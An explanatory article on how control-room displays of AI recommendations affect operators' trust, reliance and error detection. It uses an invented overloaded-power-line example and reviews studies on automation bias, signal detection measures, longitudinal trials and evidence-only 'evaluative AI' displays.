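# How control-room displays of AI recommendations affect operators' trust, teamwork and error detection

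## What an AI adviser does in a control room

In a control room, a small crew of operators monitors and controls a technical system too large to see directly, such as a power grid, a refinery, a railway network or a stretch of airspace. The operators are accountable for their actions. Some now work with AI systems that recommend actions, which they may accept, change or reject. The screen may show only the recommendation, or add the reasons for it, its expected effects, a prompt to check it, or a log of who did what. These design choices may affect how much operators trust the advice, how well they work together and whether anyone notices when the advice is wrong.

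Control-room operators spend much of a shift looking for problems and preventing them. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes this work from inside RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid. Grid operators keep the flow on each line within bounds, fit maintenance outages into the day and, above all, prevent blackouts. They can reroute power by changing how lines connect, raise or lower generation, cut consumption by a few percent, or draw on batteries. They receive forecasts for the next few hours in five-minute steps. When they foresee a problem, they mostly test remedies by hand in a simulation tool, using experience to choose which ones to try. Railway dispatchers do similar work with late trains, and air traffic controllers with converging aircraft. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*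 (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) identifies controllers' ability to monitor the airspace as the main constraint on its capacity.

Operators already have two older aids, alarms and procedures. An alarm draws attention to a measured value that has crossed a limit, such as the pressure in a vessel or the current on a line, but it normally doesn't indicate what to do. For events that engineers foresaw, such as a pump failure or a loss of supply, a written procedure gives the steps so that a tired crew need not invent them. But Marot and colleagues stress that grid operators have to study, plan and adapt, and cannot just replay scenarios from a manual. They also describe operators with dozens of screens, a great deal of information and few indications of what to do about it. An AI adviser is an attempt to help after the warning, when no written procedure fits.

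### An invented example: the overloaded line

The following example, including its numbers and place names, is invented. At 14:00, forecasts show that the power line from Ashby to Corley would carry 1,080 megawatts by 14:40, which is 108% of its 1,000-megawatt limit, because wind farms to the north are producing more than expected. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and protective equipment may disconnect it, shifting its load to neighbouring lines. The AI advises splitting a busbar at the Ashby substation.

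A busbar is a heavy metal conductor that connects several lines inside a substation. Ashby has two sections of busbar with a switch between them. While the switch is closed, the sections act as one junction, and the combined incoming power divides among the outgoing lines. More of it flows along lines with less electrical resistance, such as the one to Corley. Splitting the busbar means opening the switch, which makes the sections separate junctions. One incoming line then feeds the Corley line and another feeds a line to Denholm. The AI estimates that power on the Corley line drops to 940 megawatts (94% of its limit), while power on the Denholm line, which also has a limit of 1,000, rises from 690 to 830.

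Switching of this kind is quick, whereas Marot and colleagues point out that starting a power station can take hours. On these facts the advice is good, even though a split station offers fewer alternative paths if something else fails.

In a variation of this example, a maintenance crew phoned at 13:50 to report a damaged joint on the Denholm line, and a colleague across the room lowered that line's limit to 800 megawatts for the afternoon. Nobody has entered the new limit in the database that the AI uses, so the recommendation on the screen looks exactly as it did before. But the split would put 830 megawatts on the Denholm line, which is 104% of the new limit, so it would relieve one overload and cause another.

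### One advisory cycle

From the first measurement to the last log entry, the advice passes through seven steps.

1. Data in. Measurements of flows and switch positions arrive, along with forecasts of weather, generation and demand, and software combines them with a model of the grid. The outdated Denholm limit is a fault at this step, and everything downstream inherits it.
2. Problem detected. The software compares the forecast flows with the limits and finds the 108%. It can also miss a problem, in which case the operator gets no advice and may take the silence for good news.
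3. Action proposed. The system searches through possible switching actions and changes in generation, which on a real grid make up a very large set, and puts forward the split at Ashby.
4. Effects estimated. A simulation calculates the flows that would follow: 94% on the Corley line, 83% on the Denholm line. These figures are the projected effects.
5. Operator decides. The operator has until roughly 14:30, because the switching itself needs a few minutes.
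6. Action carried out. The operator, or a colleague in the field, opens the switch. The wind may have changed since the AI made its estimate.
7. Event recorded. The action log receives its timestamped entries: the AI proposed the split at 14:06, the operator accepted at 14:11, the switch opened at 14:13. A change list is something else. Software generates it from changes in the monitored situation, whoever or whatever caused them, so the rise in wind output would appear there too.

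The result then appears in the next round of measurements, and the cycle repeats. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a similar loop for grids, railways and air traffic, in which the AI also learns from the operator's feedback and a regulatory officer checks the final decision against set standards.

The location of the fault affects whether an operator can catch it at step 5. A careful operator might run the proposed split through the control room's own simulator before agreeing. If that simulator reads the same database, it will also return a comfortable 83%, making the operator more confident without providing any new information. Exposing the error would take a source independent of the database, in this case the colleague who took the phone call.

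### What the operator can do with the advice

An operator who accepts the advice orders the split as proposed. One who changes it might split the busbar and also trim wind output a little, to leave the Corley line more room. One who rejects it leaves the busbar alone and looks for another remedy, perhaps less generation in the north and more in the south. The operator can also verify the advice with others, by asking across the room or calling a neighbouring control centre to check whether anything about the Denholm line has changed. After a third bad recommendation in one afternoon, the operator may switch the function off for the rest of the shift. The operator can also escalate, by passing the decision to the shift supervisor or reporting the faulty database to the engineers who maintain it.

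*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, lists a similar range of interventions: correcting an output, halting a process, flagging a case, escalating a decision, and retraining or redesigning the system. It requires that the person understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have enough control to take it. Without that control, people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so, and the organisation has only an illusion of human control. An operator with ten seconds to veto a switching sequence would be in roughly that position.

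The framework also separates the task layer, where people do the work with the AI's help, from the oversight layer, where people monitor that work and intervene. In a hospital, a radiologist may read the scan with the AI's help while a senior colleague audits the decisions. A control-room operator often has to do both jobs at once. For example, the operator who needs the Corley line relieved by 14:40 is also supposed to question the proposed way of relieving it.

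Accepting the recommendation may take a single click. Rejecting it leaves the line on course for 108% and sends the operator back to manual search with less time than before, while calling a colleague interrupts that colleague's work. Time pressure therefore favours acceptance, the easiest response, even before psychology is considered.

### Why an adviser that is usually right creates a new task

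With an AI adviser, the operator's job at 14:00 is partly to judge a proposed remedy, which takes a different skill from finding one. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the AI makes ten recommendations a shift and that 98% of them are right. The operator then meets about one wrong recommendation every five shifts. Working through all fifty from scratch would probably catch it, but then the tool would save no time. Checking none of them saves time, but the operator then carries out the wrong action along with the forty-nine right ones. The operator would like to know which of the fifty to suspect, but the wrong one may look just like the rest. An adviser that was wrong half the time would be easier to handle in this respect, because nobody would follow its recommendations without checking them.

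Marot and colleagues offer a psychological explanation of the difficulty, based on two modes of thought. A fast, intuitive mode (System 1) continually produces ideas for action, and a slow, deliberate mode (System 2) accepts most of them. This works very well for experts in familiar situations, but it goes wrong when an unusual detail calls for deliberation and the expert, out of overconfidence, overlooks it. Writing in 2020, they also classed deep learning as fast thinking, because it recognises patterns quickly but cannot reason about causes. If that is right, an AI adviser gives operators a second source of quick suggestions, which they check with the same slow mode that already accepts most of their own. AI systems have changed a good deal since 2020, but the argument about human judgement does not depend on how AI is classified.

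Marot and colleagues name over-reliance and the loss of skill as among the most damaging dangers for control rooms. Operators today know their own area of the grid in depth, but persuasive recommendations could lead them to rely on the tool until that knowledge fades. They would then lack it when the tool fails. The worry goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which observed that automation leaves people the hardest cases and so demands more skill of them. Marot and colleagues give a reasoned warning about a tool still at the design stage, with no measurements of operators to support it. Their remedy, regular training and continued manual problem-solving, was also only a proposal.

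Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. Handover means taking over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means intervening on wrong outputs and leaving right ones alone, up to the point where the human and AI together outperform either alone. Whether error detection reduces harm depends, they argue, on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is, and whether the available interventions work. The faulty advice at Ashby is hard to detect. Nothing has visibly broken down to prompt a handover, and the only clue is a phone call that the AI's data do not include.

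### Trust, reliance and situation awareness

Trust is the operator's attitude to the AI. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, where a rating of six out of seven for dependability would indicate trust. Reliance is behaviour, such as opening the switch at Ashby because the AI recommended it. An operator may report little trust in the AI and still rely on it, accepting every recommendation on a busy night because there is no time to do anything else.

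Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, such as splitting the busbar on the afternoon when the Denholm line can take only 800 megawatts. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right, such as refusing the same split on a day when the old limit still holds. Much of the literature calls these misuse and disuse. Reducing one can easily increase the other, since an operator who rejects everything never over-relies. Evaluations therefore need to count both the wrong and the right recommendations that operators reject. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the AI is in the current situation. An operator with calibrated trust accepts its advice on an ordinary windy afternoon and grows wary on a day when crews keep phoning in temporary limits.

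Automation bias is the tendency to use automated advice instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself, as when the operator reads "83%" and does not ask whether anything has changed on the Denholm line. The term describes how an operator reaches a decision, whereas over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that is wrong. Because the advice is usually right, an operator can regularly show this bias for months without a bad result.

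Situation awareness is the operator's understanding of the system's current state, what that state means and how it is likely to change. An operator at Ashby has situation awareness if they know that the Denholm limit has fallen, understand that this removes the margin the split depends on, and expect the wind to make the situation critical by 14:40.

Transparency is the information on the display about what the AI proposes, why, and what outcome it predicts. The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts this information into three levels.

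| SAT level | What the display shows | At Ashby |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goals and proposed actions | "Relieve the Corley line: split the busbar at Ashby." |
| 2 | Reasoning | "Northern wind output is rising, and the Denholm line has room to spare." |
| 3 | Projected outcomes and their uncertainty | "After the split: Corley 94%, Denholm 83%, each give or take 3 points." |

In the faulty version of the case, level 2 would give an attentive operator a chance to notice the mistake, since anyone who overheard the phone call knows that the Denholm line has no room to spare. Level 3 gives a precise figure with an error margin, but the figure is wrong by far more than that margin because it is based on an outdated limit. More transparency could therefore expose the mistake or make it more convincing, and the definitions of the levels alone are not enough to determine which effect would be stronger.

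### Where such tools stand in late 2026

Advisory AI has reached power-grid control rooms but is not widely used there. Marot and colleagues wrote in 2020 that operators had little decision support of this kind. Five years later, Leyli-abadi and colleagues wrote that operators still had limited access to automated support and did a good deal of manual exploration. They name GridOptions, which lays out evidence for and against several options, as the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission system operator (a company that runs a high-voltage grid). The paper's contributors include staff of one such company, TenneT, so this claim comes from people close to the field rather than outside reviewers.

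Their paper belongs to AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding that develops AI decision support for power grids, railways and air traffic. Participants include RTE, TenneT, the Swiss Federal Railways (SBB), universities and research institutes. The 2025 framework describes how operators and AI should work together, with four forms of support through the interface: explaining the AI's assistance, letting operators explore a problem, requiring them to contribute, and showing them their own habits so that they can notice biases. The paper does not test whether any of these improves decisions. According to the paper, railway dispatchers already use traffic management systems with varying levels of automation. SBB's Rail Control System, for instance, provides real-time monitoring and routing options. Traditional systems of this type rely heavily on operations research,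 an older family of mathematical planning methods, and interest in machine learning is more recent.

Process plants such as refineries are the other setting for advisory tools. Honeywell, a large supplier of plant control systems, markets one called Experion Operations Assistant. The company's claims about its own product are no substitute for an independent trial of how often operators follow good advice and catch bad advice.

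Nuclear power has made less progress with control-room AI than its adoption figures suggest. In October 2026 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI that year and that most had accepted. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report as saying that the two main language-model products "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". They deal with paperwork. One of them is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which its developer, Atomic Canyon (2026), made available across the North American fleet in August after six months of pilots. Staff ask it questions in plain language and get answers that cite source records. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*, those records include regulatory guides, industry standards and technical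 reports, and a second assistant handles operating experience, the industry's record of past events. A troubleshooting function is still in development, with a pilot planned for later in 2026.

The other product comes from Nuclearn, a start-up with more than 65 US partners. Its tools search plant records so that staff can file regulatory paperwork faster or find out how someone solved a similar fault years ago. A wrong answer can still do harm if an engineer acts on it, but it goes through a slower process of handling and review before it affects the plant than a recommendation to an operator with half an hour to act.

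Some nuclear tools forecast reactor conditions or diagnose faults rather than handle documents. Nuclear News' *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award* (2025) describes ThermalLimits.ai, an application that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors. Blue Wave AI Labs worked on it with the energy company Constellation and with Southern Nuclear, a subsidiary of the Southern Company. Such a forecast is not yet a recommended action, and Argonne National Laboratory's research on a diagnostic tool, PRO-AID, comes closer to operators' work. According to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*, PRO-AID is meant to present diagnostic information clearly enough for operators to find and deal with faults faster. In August 2026, Nuclearn (2026) announced a collaboration with GSE Solutions, which builds training simulators for nuclear plants.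 Nuclearn's plans include using simulators and their data to build "AI-assisted operator decision support".

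## Measuring trust, reliance and error detection

Researchers have mostly judged AI advisers by asking users how much they trust them. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed recent experiments and concluded that these ratings do not necessarily show whether people follow right advice and reject wrong advice. The operators at Ashby might rate the AI highly because it has agreed with them all month, but that rating would not show whether they would notice the outdated limit on the Denholm line. To find out, a researcher has to give them wrong advice and record how they respond.

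### What trust questionnaires measure

A typical trust questionnaire asks operators how much they agree with a list of statements about a system. The checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 has twelve statements, several of them about suspicion or wariness, rated from one to seven. Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire, from the same year, divides trust into five parts. Reliability, technical competence and understandability concern what the operator thinks of the system. Faith (a belief that it will cope with untested situations) and personal attachment (a preference for working with it) concern feelings. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) used a shorter scale in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, in which students rated six statements after each block of 100 decisions.

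These scales measure an operator's trust in the system in general, not whether the operator will catch a particular error. An operator could give a score of four out of five after checking every recommendation and finding the AI reliable, or without ever having checked one.

An operator can trust a tool less than written procedures and still perform better with it in some respects. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, used Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire in a replica grid control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. Their single participant solved seven simulated grid problems, each with and without ACAT, an early-stage neural-network tool that recommended remedies. After each run he rated either ACAT or the written procedures. In five of the seven scenarios he trusted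 ACAT less than the procedures on every part of the scale. In one of those five, which began with the loss of a transformer, he intervened in the grid about half as much with ACAT as without it. This was an improvement because interventions cost money and carry risk, but he also took about twice as long with ACAT and ran more checks. He had already solved the same scenario without the tool, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and one person's results are weak evidence about operators in general.

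In larger samples, questionnaire answers are linked to behaviour, but only loosely. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on an AI correlated with how often they followed its advice at r = 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between participants. Those who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less. If that holds for operators, a display that directs them to the evidence could score lower on a trust questionnaire. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes from earlier research that people may also accept advice despite reservations about the system.

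### Counting what operators do

The two basic behavioural measures are the percentage of correct recommendations that operators accept and the percentage of wrong ones that they reject, called the correct rejection rate. The overall rate of agreement with the AI does not separate the two, so a rise could mean that operators accept more good advice, more bad advice or both. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight reported this agreement rate and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not separate the two measures either.

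Verification behaviour is what operators do to check a recommendation before deciding, such as opening a data page, running a simulation or phoning a colleague. Wenskovitch and colleagues wrote a script that recorded each change to the equipment, with timestamps showing when the participant recalculated the power flows. Such a record shows that someone checked, but not whether the check could have exposed the error. For example, a simulation run on Ashby's outdated database could not have exposed it.

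Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A four-second decision may come from an expert who recognised a familiar situation or from a tired operator who clicked without reading. The interpretation also depends on which decisions researchers time. Tatasciore and colleagues timed only correct decisions, a common practice that leaves out how quickly people accepted wrong advice.

All of these measures except decision time and counts of checks depend on knowing which advice was right. In an experiment, the researcher can design the task so that the right answer is known. But several remedies may work on a grid, some better than others, so Wenskovitch and colleagues also scored the outcome by adding up how far each piece of equipment remained outside its limits after the participant had finished.

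### Sensitivity and response bias

Operators can reject more wrong advice either by getting better at telling it from right advice or by becoming more reluctant to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two changes separately.

The theory assumes that each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how sound it is. Right recommendations look sounder on average, but the two groups overlap: some good advice looks odd, and some bad advice, like the split at Ashby, looks fine. The operator accepts whatever looks sounder than a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread), as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. Response bias, written c, gives the position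 of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the groups. Researchers calculate both from two percentages:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of right advice that operators accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, so the correct rejection rate is 1 − F. The function z converts a percentage into the point on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average, that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. It changes faster near 0% and 100%, so going from 90% to 99% raises z about four times as much as going from 50% to 60%.

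A d′ of 0 means that the operator cannot tell right advice from wrong. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which applies signal detection theory to AI advisers, a negative c means a general leaning towards accepting advice and a positive c a leaning towards rejecting it. The meaning of the sign depends on what the researcher counts as a "hit". In studies of hazard recognition, such as *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), a hit is a hazard correctly identified, so a readiness to say yes is a readiness to see danger. In studies of AI advice, a hit is usually the acceptance of a right recommendation, so the same readiness is a tendency to accept the AI's recommendations.

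A hypothetical example shows why the separation matters. Operators receive 200 recommendations, 160 right and 40 wrong, first with display A and then with display B.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 160) | 144 (90%) | 152 (95%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 40) | 24 (60%) | 28 (70%) |
| Errors caught (of 40) | 16 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 200) | 160 | 164 |
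| d′ | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| c | −0.77 | −1.08 |

Operators make four more correct decisions in total with display B, because they accept eight more good recommendations but let through only four more errors. Their d′ is also slightly higher. They catch fewer errors because they accept advice more readily, which is a change in c. With the same c as with display A, their d′ of 1.12 would mean catching about 17 of the 40 errors while still accepting 91% of the good recommendations.

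The difference in d′ is also too small to distinguish from chance with 200 decisions. If the decisions are independent, each d′ value has a standard error of about 0.25, nearly three times the difference.

With display B, operators make eight fewer needless rejections but take four more wrong actions than with display A, so A is preferable if a wrong action does more than twice the harm of a needless rejection. That seems likely in a control room, where rejecting a good remedy usually means looking for another, while accepting a bad one may overload a second line.

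Real experiments have produced similar patterns. With a fuller display, the students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study reported more trust, had a higher d′ and leaned further towards agreeing, but their correct rejection rate hardly changed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions, but participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that accuracy and agreement rates can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

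### When one recommendation in a hundred is wrong

In the example, someone who accepted all 200 recommendations without reading them would make 160 correct decisions, as many as the operators with display A. The comparison makes even less sense with a better AI. Suppose operators keep the same acceptance rates but only 1% of 10,000 recommendations are wrong.

| | Right advice accepted (of 9,900) | Errors caught (of 100) | Correct decisions |
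|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 8,910 | 40 | 8,950 (89.5%) |
| Display B | 9,405 | 30 | 9,435 (94.4%) |
| Accepting everything | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 (99%) |

Overall accuracy now almost entirely reflects how often operators follow the AI, because the 100 wrong recommendations barely affect the total. The operator who catches none of the errors gets the best score. An evaluation that reports only overall accuracy would therefore favour whichever display produced the most agreement.

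Leaning towards acceptance can still be sensible. *Beyond AI advice* finds that it improves performance when the AI is more accurate than the person and can reduce it when the person is more accurate. According to *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018), the best cut-off depends on how common each kind of case is and how harmful or beneficial each outcome is. At a 1% error rate, operators using display B make 495 fewer needless rejections for every 10 extra errors they let through. Display A would then be preferable only if a wrong action did more than about 50 times the harm of a needless rejection. A wrong action that caused a blackout would surely do that much harm, though one that caused a brief overload might not.

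Rare errors are also hard to study. At an error rate of 1%, collecting 40 errors takes 4,000 recommendations, or 400 shifts at ten recommendations a shift. An experiment with 200 recommendations would contain about two errors, so an operator's correct rejection rate could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The formulas fail at 0% and 100%, where z has no finite value. Tatasciore and colleagues used a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. This changes little when there are dozens of wrong recommendations, but with only two, an operator who accepted both gets an acceptance rate of 75%, and the resulting d′ depends heavily on the correction.

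Researchers make the AI in their experiments less accurate than one a control room would buy. Tatasciore and colleagues set theirs to be right 75% of the time, partly to get enough data for statistical analysis.

### Comparing decisions before and after the advice

The measures so far leave out what the operator would have done alone. Someone who accepts a wrong recommendation may have abandoned a correct judgement, or may have been about to make the same mistake anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures to separate these cases. The participant first decides without help, then sees the advice, then decides again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

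- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which the person's final decision was right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which the person's final decision was still right.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and an ideal user would score 1 on each. Neither counts cases where the person and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start, because agreement in those cases does not show whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

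Suppose the operators with display A in the invented case had first recorded their own judgement. Of the 160 times the AI was right, they were wrong at first 40 times and switched to the correct advice in 24 of those, so relative AI reliance is 24/40, or 60%. Of the 40 times the AI was wrong, they were right at first 32 times and kept their judgement in 16 of those, so relative self-reliance is 16/32, or 50%. Of the 24 AI errors they accepted, 16 replaced a correct judgement and eight matched their own mistake. A better display of the AI's reasons might not help with those eight unless it also taught the operators something about the grid.

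The two measures can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples raised relative AI reliance but lowered relative self-reliance. Reporting only relative AI reliance would have shown an improvement and missed the decline in self-reliance.

The method requires people to make a first decision before they see the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review used this sequence. A control-room operator usually sees the alarm and the AI's proposal almost together, before forming a view. Asking for a view first changes the task and may make people more critical of the advice, so the results may not apply to a display that shows the recommendation immediately.

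### From a two-hour experiment to months of work

When one in four recommendations is wrong, a student has good reason to keep checking. Tatasciore and colleagues also told participants after every decision whether the AI had been right, during a two-hour session. An operator may go weeks without a wrong recommendation, and checking can start to seem pointless. The operator may also never learn that a rejected recommendation would have worked. Laboratory studies are therefore more likely to overestimate than underestimate how often operators using a display would detect errors, although trained operators know their system far better than students know an invented task. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and they found little research on how reliance develops over time.

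The same gap appears in a much larger set of studies. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed as people kept using the algorithm or persisted after they stopped. The median number of decisions per person was 28. At a 1% error rate, about three-quarters of people who saw 28 recommendations would never see a wrong one. An AI tool did the first screening for their review and one researcher corrected its output, so the counts may contain some errors.

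Wang and Baiocchi recommend estimating four effects. For a control room six months after the AI's introduction, they would be:

- The immediate effect compares operators who receive advice for the first time in month six with operators who have never had it.
- The habituation effect compares operators who have had advice throughout with those who first receive it in month six.
- The global effect compares operators who have had advice throughout with those who have never had it. It equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect.
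- The skilling effect compares operators who lose the advice in month six with those who never had it. A negative value means that people have become worse at working alone, the danger that Marot and colleagues raised for grid operators.

A global effect near zero could therefore hide a useful tool whose benefit wore off. Researchers could not tell from the numbers alone whether operators had begun to accept every recommendation or ignore them all, so Wang and Baiocchi suggest interviews.

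To estimate all four, they propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Researchers randomly assign people to have advice throughout, never have it, or start or stop having it at staggered times. At any point in the trial, they can then compare newcomers, long-term users and people who have just lost the tool.

A common alternative is to randomise which of each person's decisions come with advice, but habits carry over between cases. Wang and Baiocchi model an automation bias that grows with exposure. When every decision comes with advice, the bias eventually adds a fixed amount to the chance that a person agrees with the algorithm. In their model, a long trial that gives advice on half of the decisions would measure only half of the increase expected in a control room where every decision comes with advice.

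Their model scores each decision only as correct or incorrect, so growing automation bias raises the score when the algorithm is right more often than not. This is the same problem as with the 10,000 recommendations, but spread over time. A trial of a control-room adviser would need to estimate the four effects separately for wrong recommendations, because otherwise a decline in vigilance could be recorded as a benefit.

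The design also needs many participants. In Wang and Baiocchi's simulations of growing automation bias, it estimated the global effect more accurately than randomising each decision only when there were at least about 175 participants if habits were strong, or about 3,700 if they were weak. Few control rooms could supply even 175. Operators who share a room also influence one another, which violates an assumption of the basic design. For such cases, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising whole groups. Here the groups would be crews or control centres, leaving fewer units to compare. For a small staff, they suggest considering a simpler trial in which some people always have the advice and others never do. This trial can measure the global effect, but it cannot separate habituation from the immediate effect or show what happens when the AI is taken away.

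## Showing one recommendation, several options or only the evidence

The AI at Ashby compared many switching actions, but the display showed the operator only the top-ranked one. The designers could have shown more of the comparison, either as a ranked list or as several options with the evidence for and against each. They could also have shown only the evidence and left the operator to think of an action. The operator's mental task differs with each display, and so do the ways it can go wrong.

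### Four displays for the overloaded line

A display that highlights a single answer, such as "Split the busbar at Ashby", is the quickest to use because the operator only has to judge whether that action is acceptable. But it doesn't help an operator who rejects the split think of alternatives.

A ranked list might put the split first, the split plus a small cut in wind output second, and a shift of generation from north to south third. The operator can compare the options, but the ranking doesn't show how much better one is than the next. Rejecting the top option is easier than rejecting a single recommendation, because the operator already has alternatives. The list doesn't help operators who read only the first option, as they may well do under time pressure.

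The display could instead present the same three actions unranked, each with the resulting load on every line, the number of switches to move and the drawbacks. The operator then has to keep three sets of figures in mind while weighing a lower load on the Corley line against cutting wind power. On the afternoon when the limit was outdated, the margin for the Denholm line would be wrong in all three sets, so the extra options would not help the operator spot the mistake. But an operator who had overheard the phone call could turn at once to the generation shift, which puts no extra load on the Denholm line.

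An evidence-only display lists forecast loads, spare capacity and switch positions. The operator has to come up with possible actions as well as compare them, and may never think of splitting the busbar. The AI can still mislead the operator by showing false evidence. For example, "Denholm line: 310 megawatts spare" would be false that afternoon, and it would lead the operator towards the same split.

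### Miller's case for evaluative AI

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues for withholding the recommendation. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you the answer and the reasons for it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you propose, then gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller described them at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, though what people prefer may differ from what helps them decide.

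Miller calls a tool that works like Prudence "evaluative AI". It may reduce the number of options, but the person chooses which ones to examine and gets evidence for and against each. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions reduces seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who opens one of them, basal cell carcinoma, sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

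Miller starts from the observation that people who receive an answer tend to fixate on it. Explanations often fail to prevent this because many people barely read them and the explanations usually justify the AI's choice. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this approach "recommend and defend". Experts tend to use intuition to narrow a problem to a few possibilities and then test those against the evidence, according to research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues. Miller concludes that a tool should supply evidence for that testing instead of a recommendation that people could follow blindly.

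But people can also follow evidence blindly, and one study that Miller cites only partly supports his conclusion. Among trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good argument for displaying the evidence against an option, but a weaker one for hiding the recommendation, since the conclusion to be tested could also come from an AI.

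Miller limits his proposal to medium- or high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore. Planning tomorrow's grid fits these conditions better than the Ashby overload, where the operator has less than half an hour. Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that evaluative AI is unlikely to reduce mental effort.

### Two experiments with members of the public

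In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with 302 people recruited online, who judged whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for all three price bands, also without the answer.

The evidence took the form of a "weight" for each feature of the house:

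weight = log [P(feature | this price band) / P(feature | other price bands)]

If low-priced houses are twice as likely as other houses to be old, being old has a weight of log 2 in favour of the "low" price band. A negative weight counts against the band.

| | AI's answer and its evidence | Evidence for the AI's answer only | Evidence for every price band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same choice as the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
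| Different choice from the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a person states and what turns out to be true. People who saw evidence for every band had the best score. They were also better at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones than people who saw its answer, with a d′ of roughly 0.6 against 0.3, based on group averages. A general reluctance to agree with the AI therefore doesn't fully explain the improvement.

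The AI in this experiment was wrong about half of the houses, so scepticism was unusually useful. If the same percentages applied to the earlier example of 10,000 recommendations with 1% wrong, showing evidence for every option would catch about 21 more errors than showing the answer, but would also lead to about 650 more needless rejections. The evidence could also mislead people: for one house, everyone who saw it chose "medium" because all of it favoured that option, but the right answer was "high".

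In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) found no reliable difference in accuracy between five groups given different kinds of AI help or none. The 375 participants in Germany estimated how likely it was that each of four people earned more than the median income, using 20 facts about each person. One group had no help. The others saw the AI's estimate, the evidence for and against, both, or two buttons that opened the evidence. The group with the buttons had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the group that saw only the AI's estimate, but a difference of this size could be due to chance.

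Only 63% of the people with buttons opened both sides of the evidence every time. Unopened evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw the evidence automatically did not do reliably better than those without AI either. When asked afterwards how they had decided, people without AI mentioned about three facts on average, while those with the buttons mentioned 1.6. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that people with the buttons had handed over some of their thinking, even though the AI never gave them an answer.

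*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* compared the two approaches with 290 people. Those who received recommendations performed just as well, but they needed less evidence before deciding and made a different mix of errors. Experts were as susceptible to these effects as novices. Miller co-authored both this paper and the house-price study, so the experimental support for his idea comes largely from his own work. Kornowicz's independent test found no support for it.

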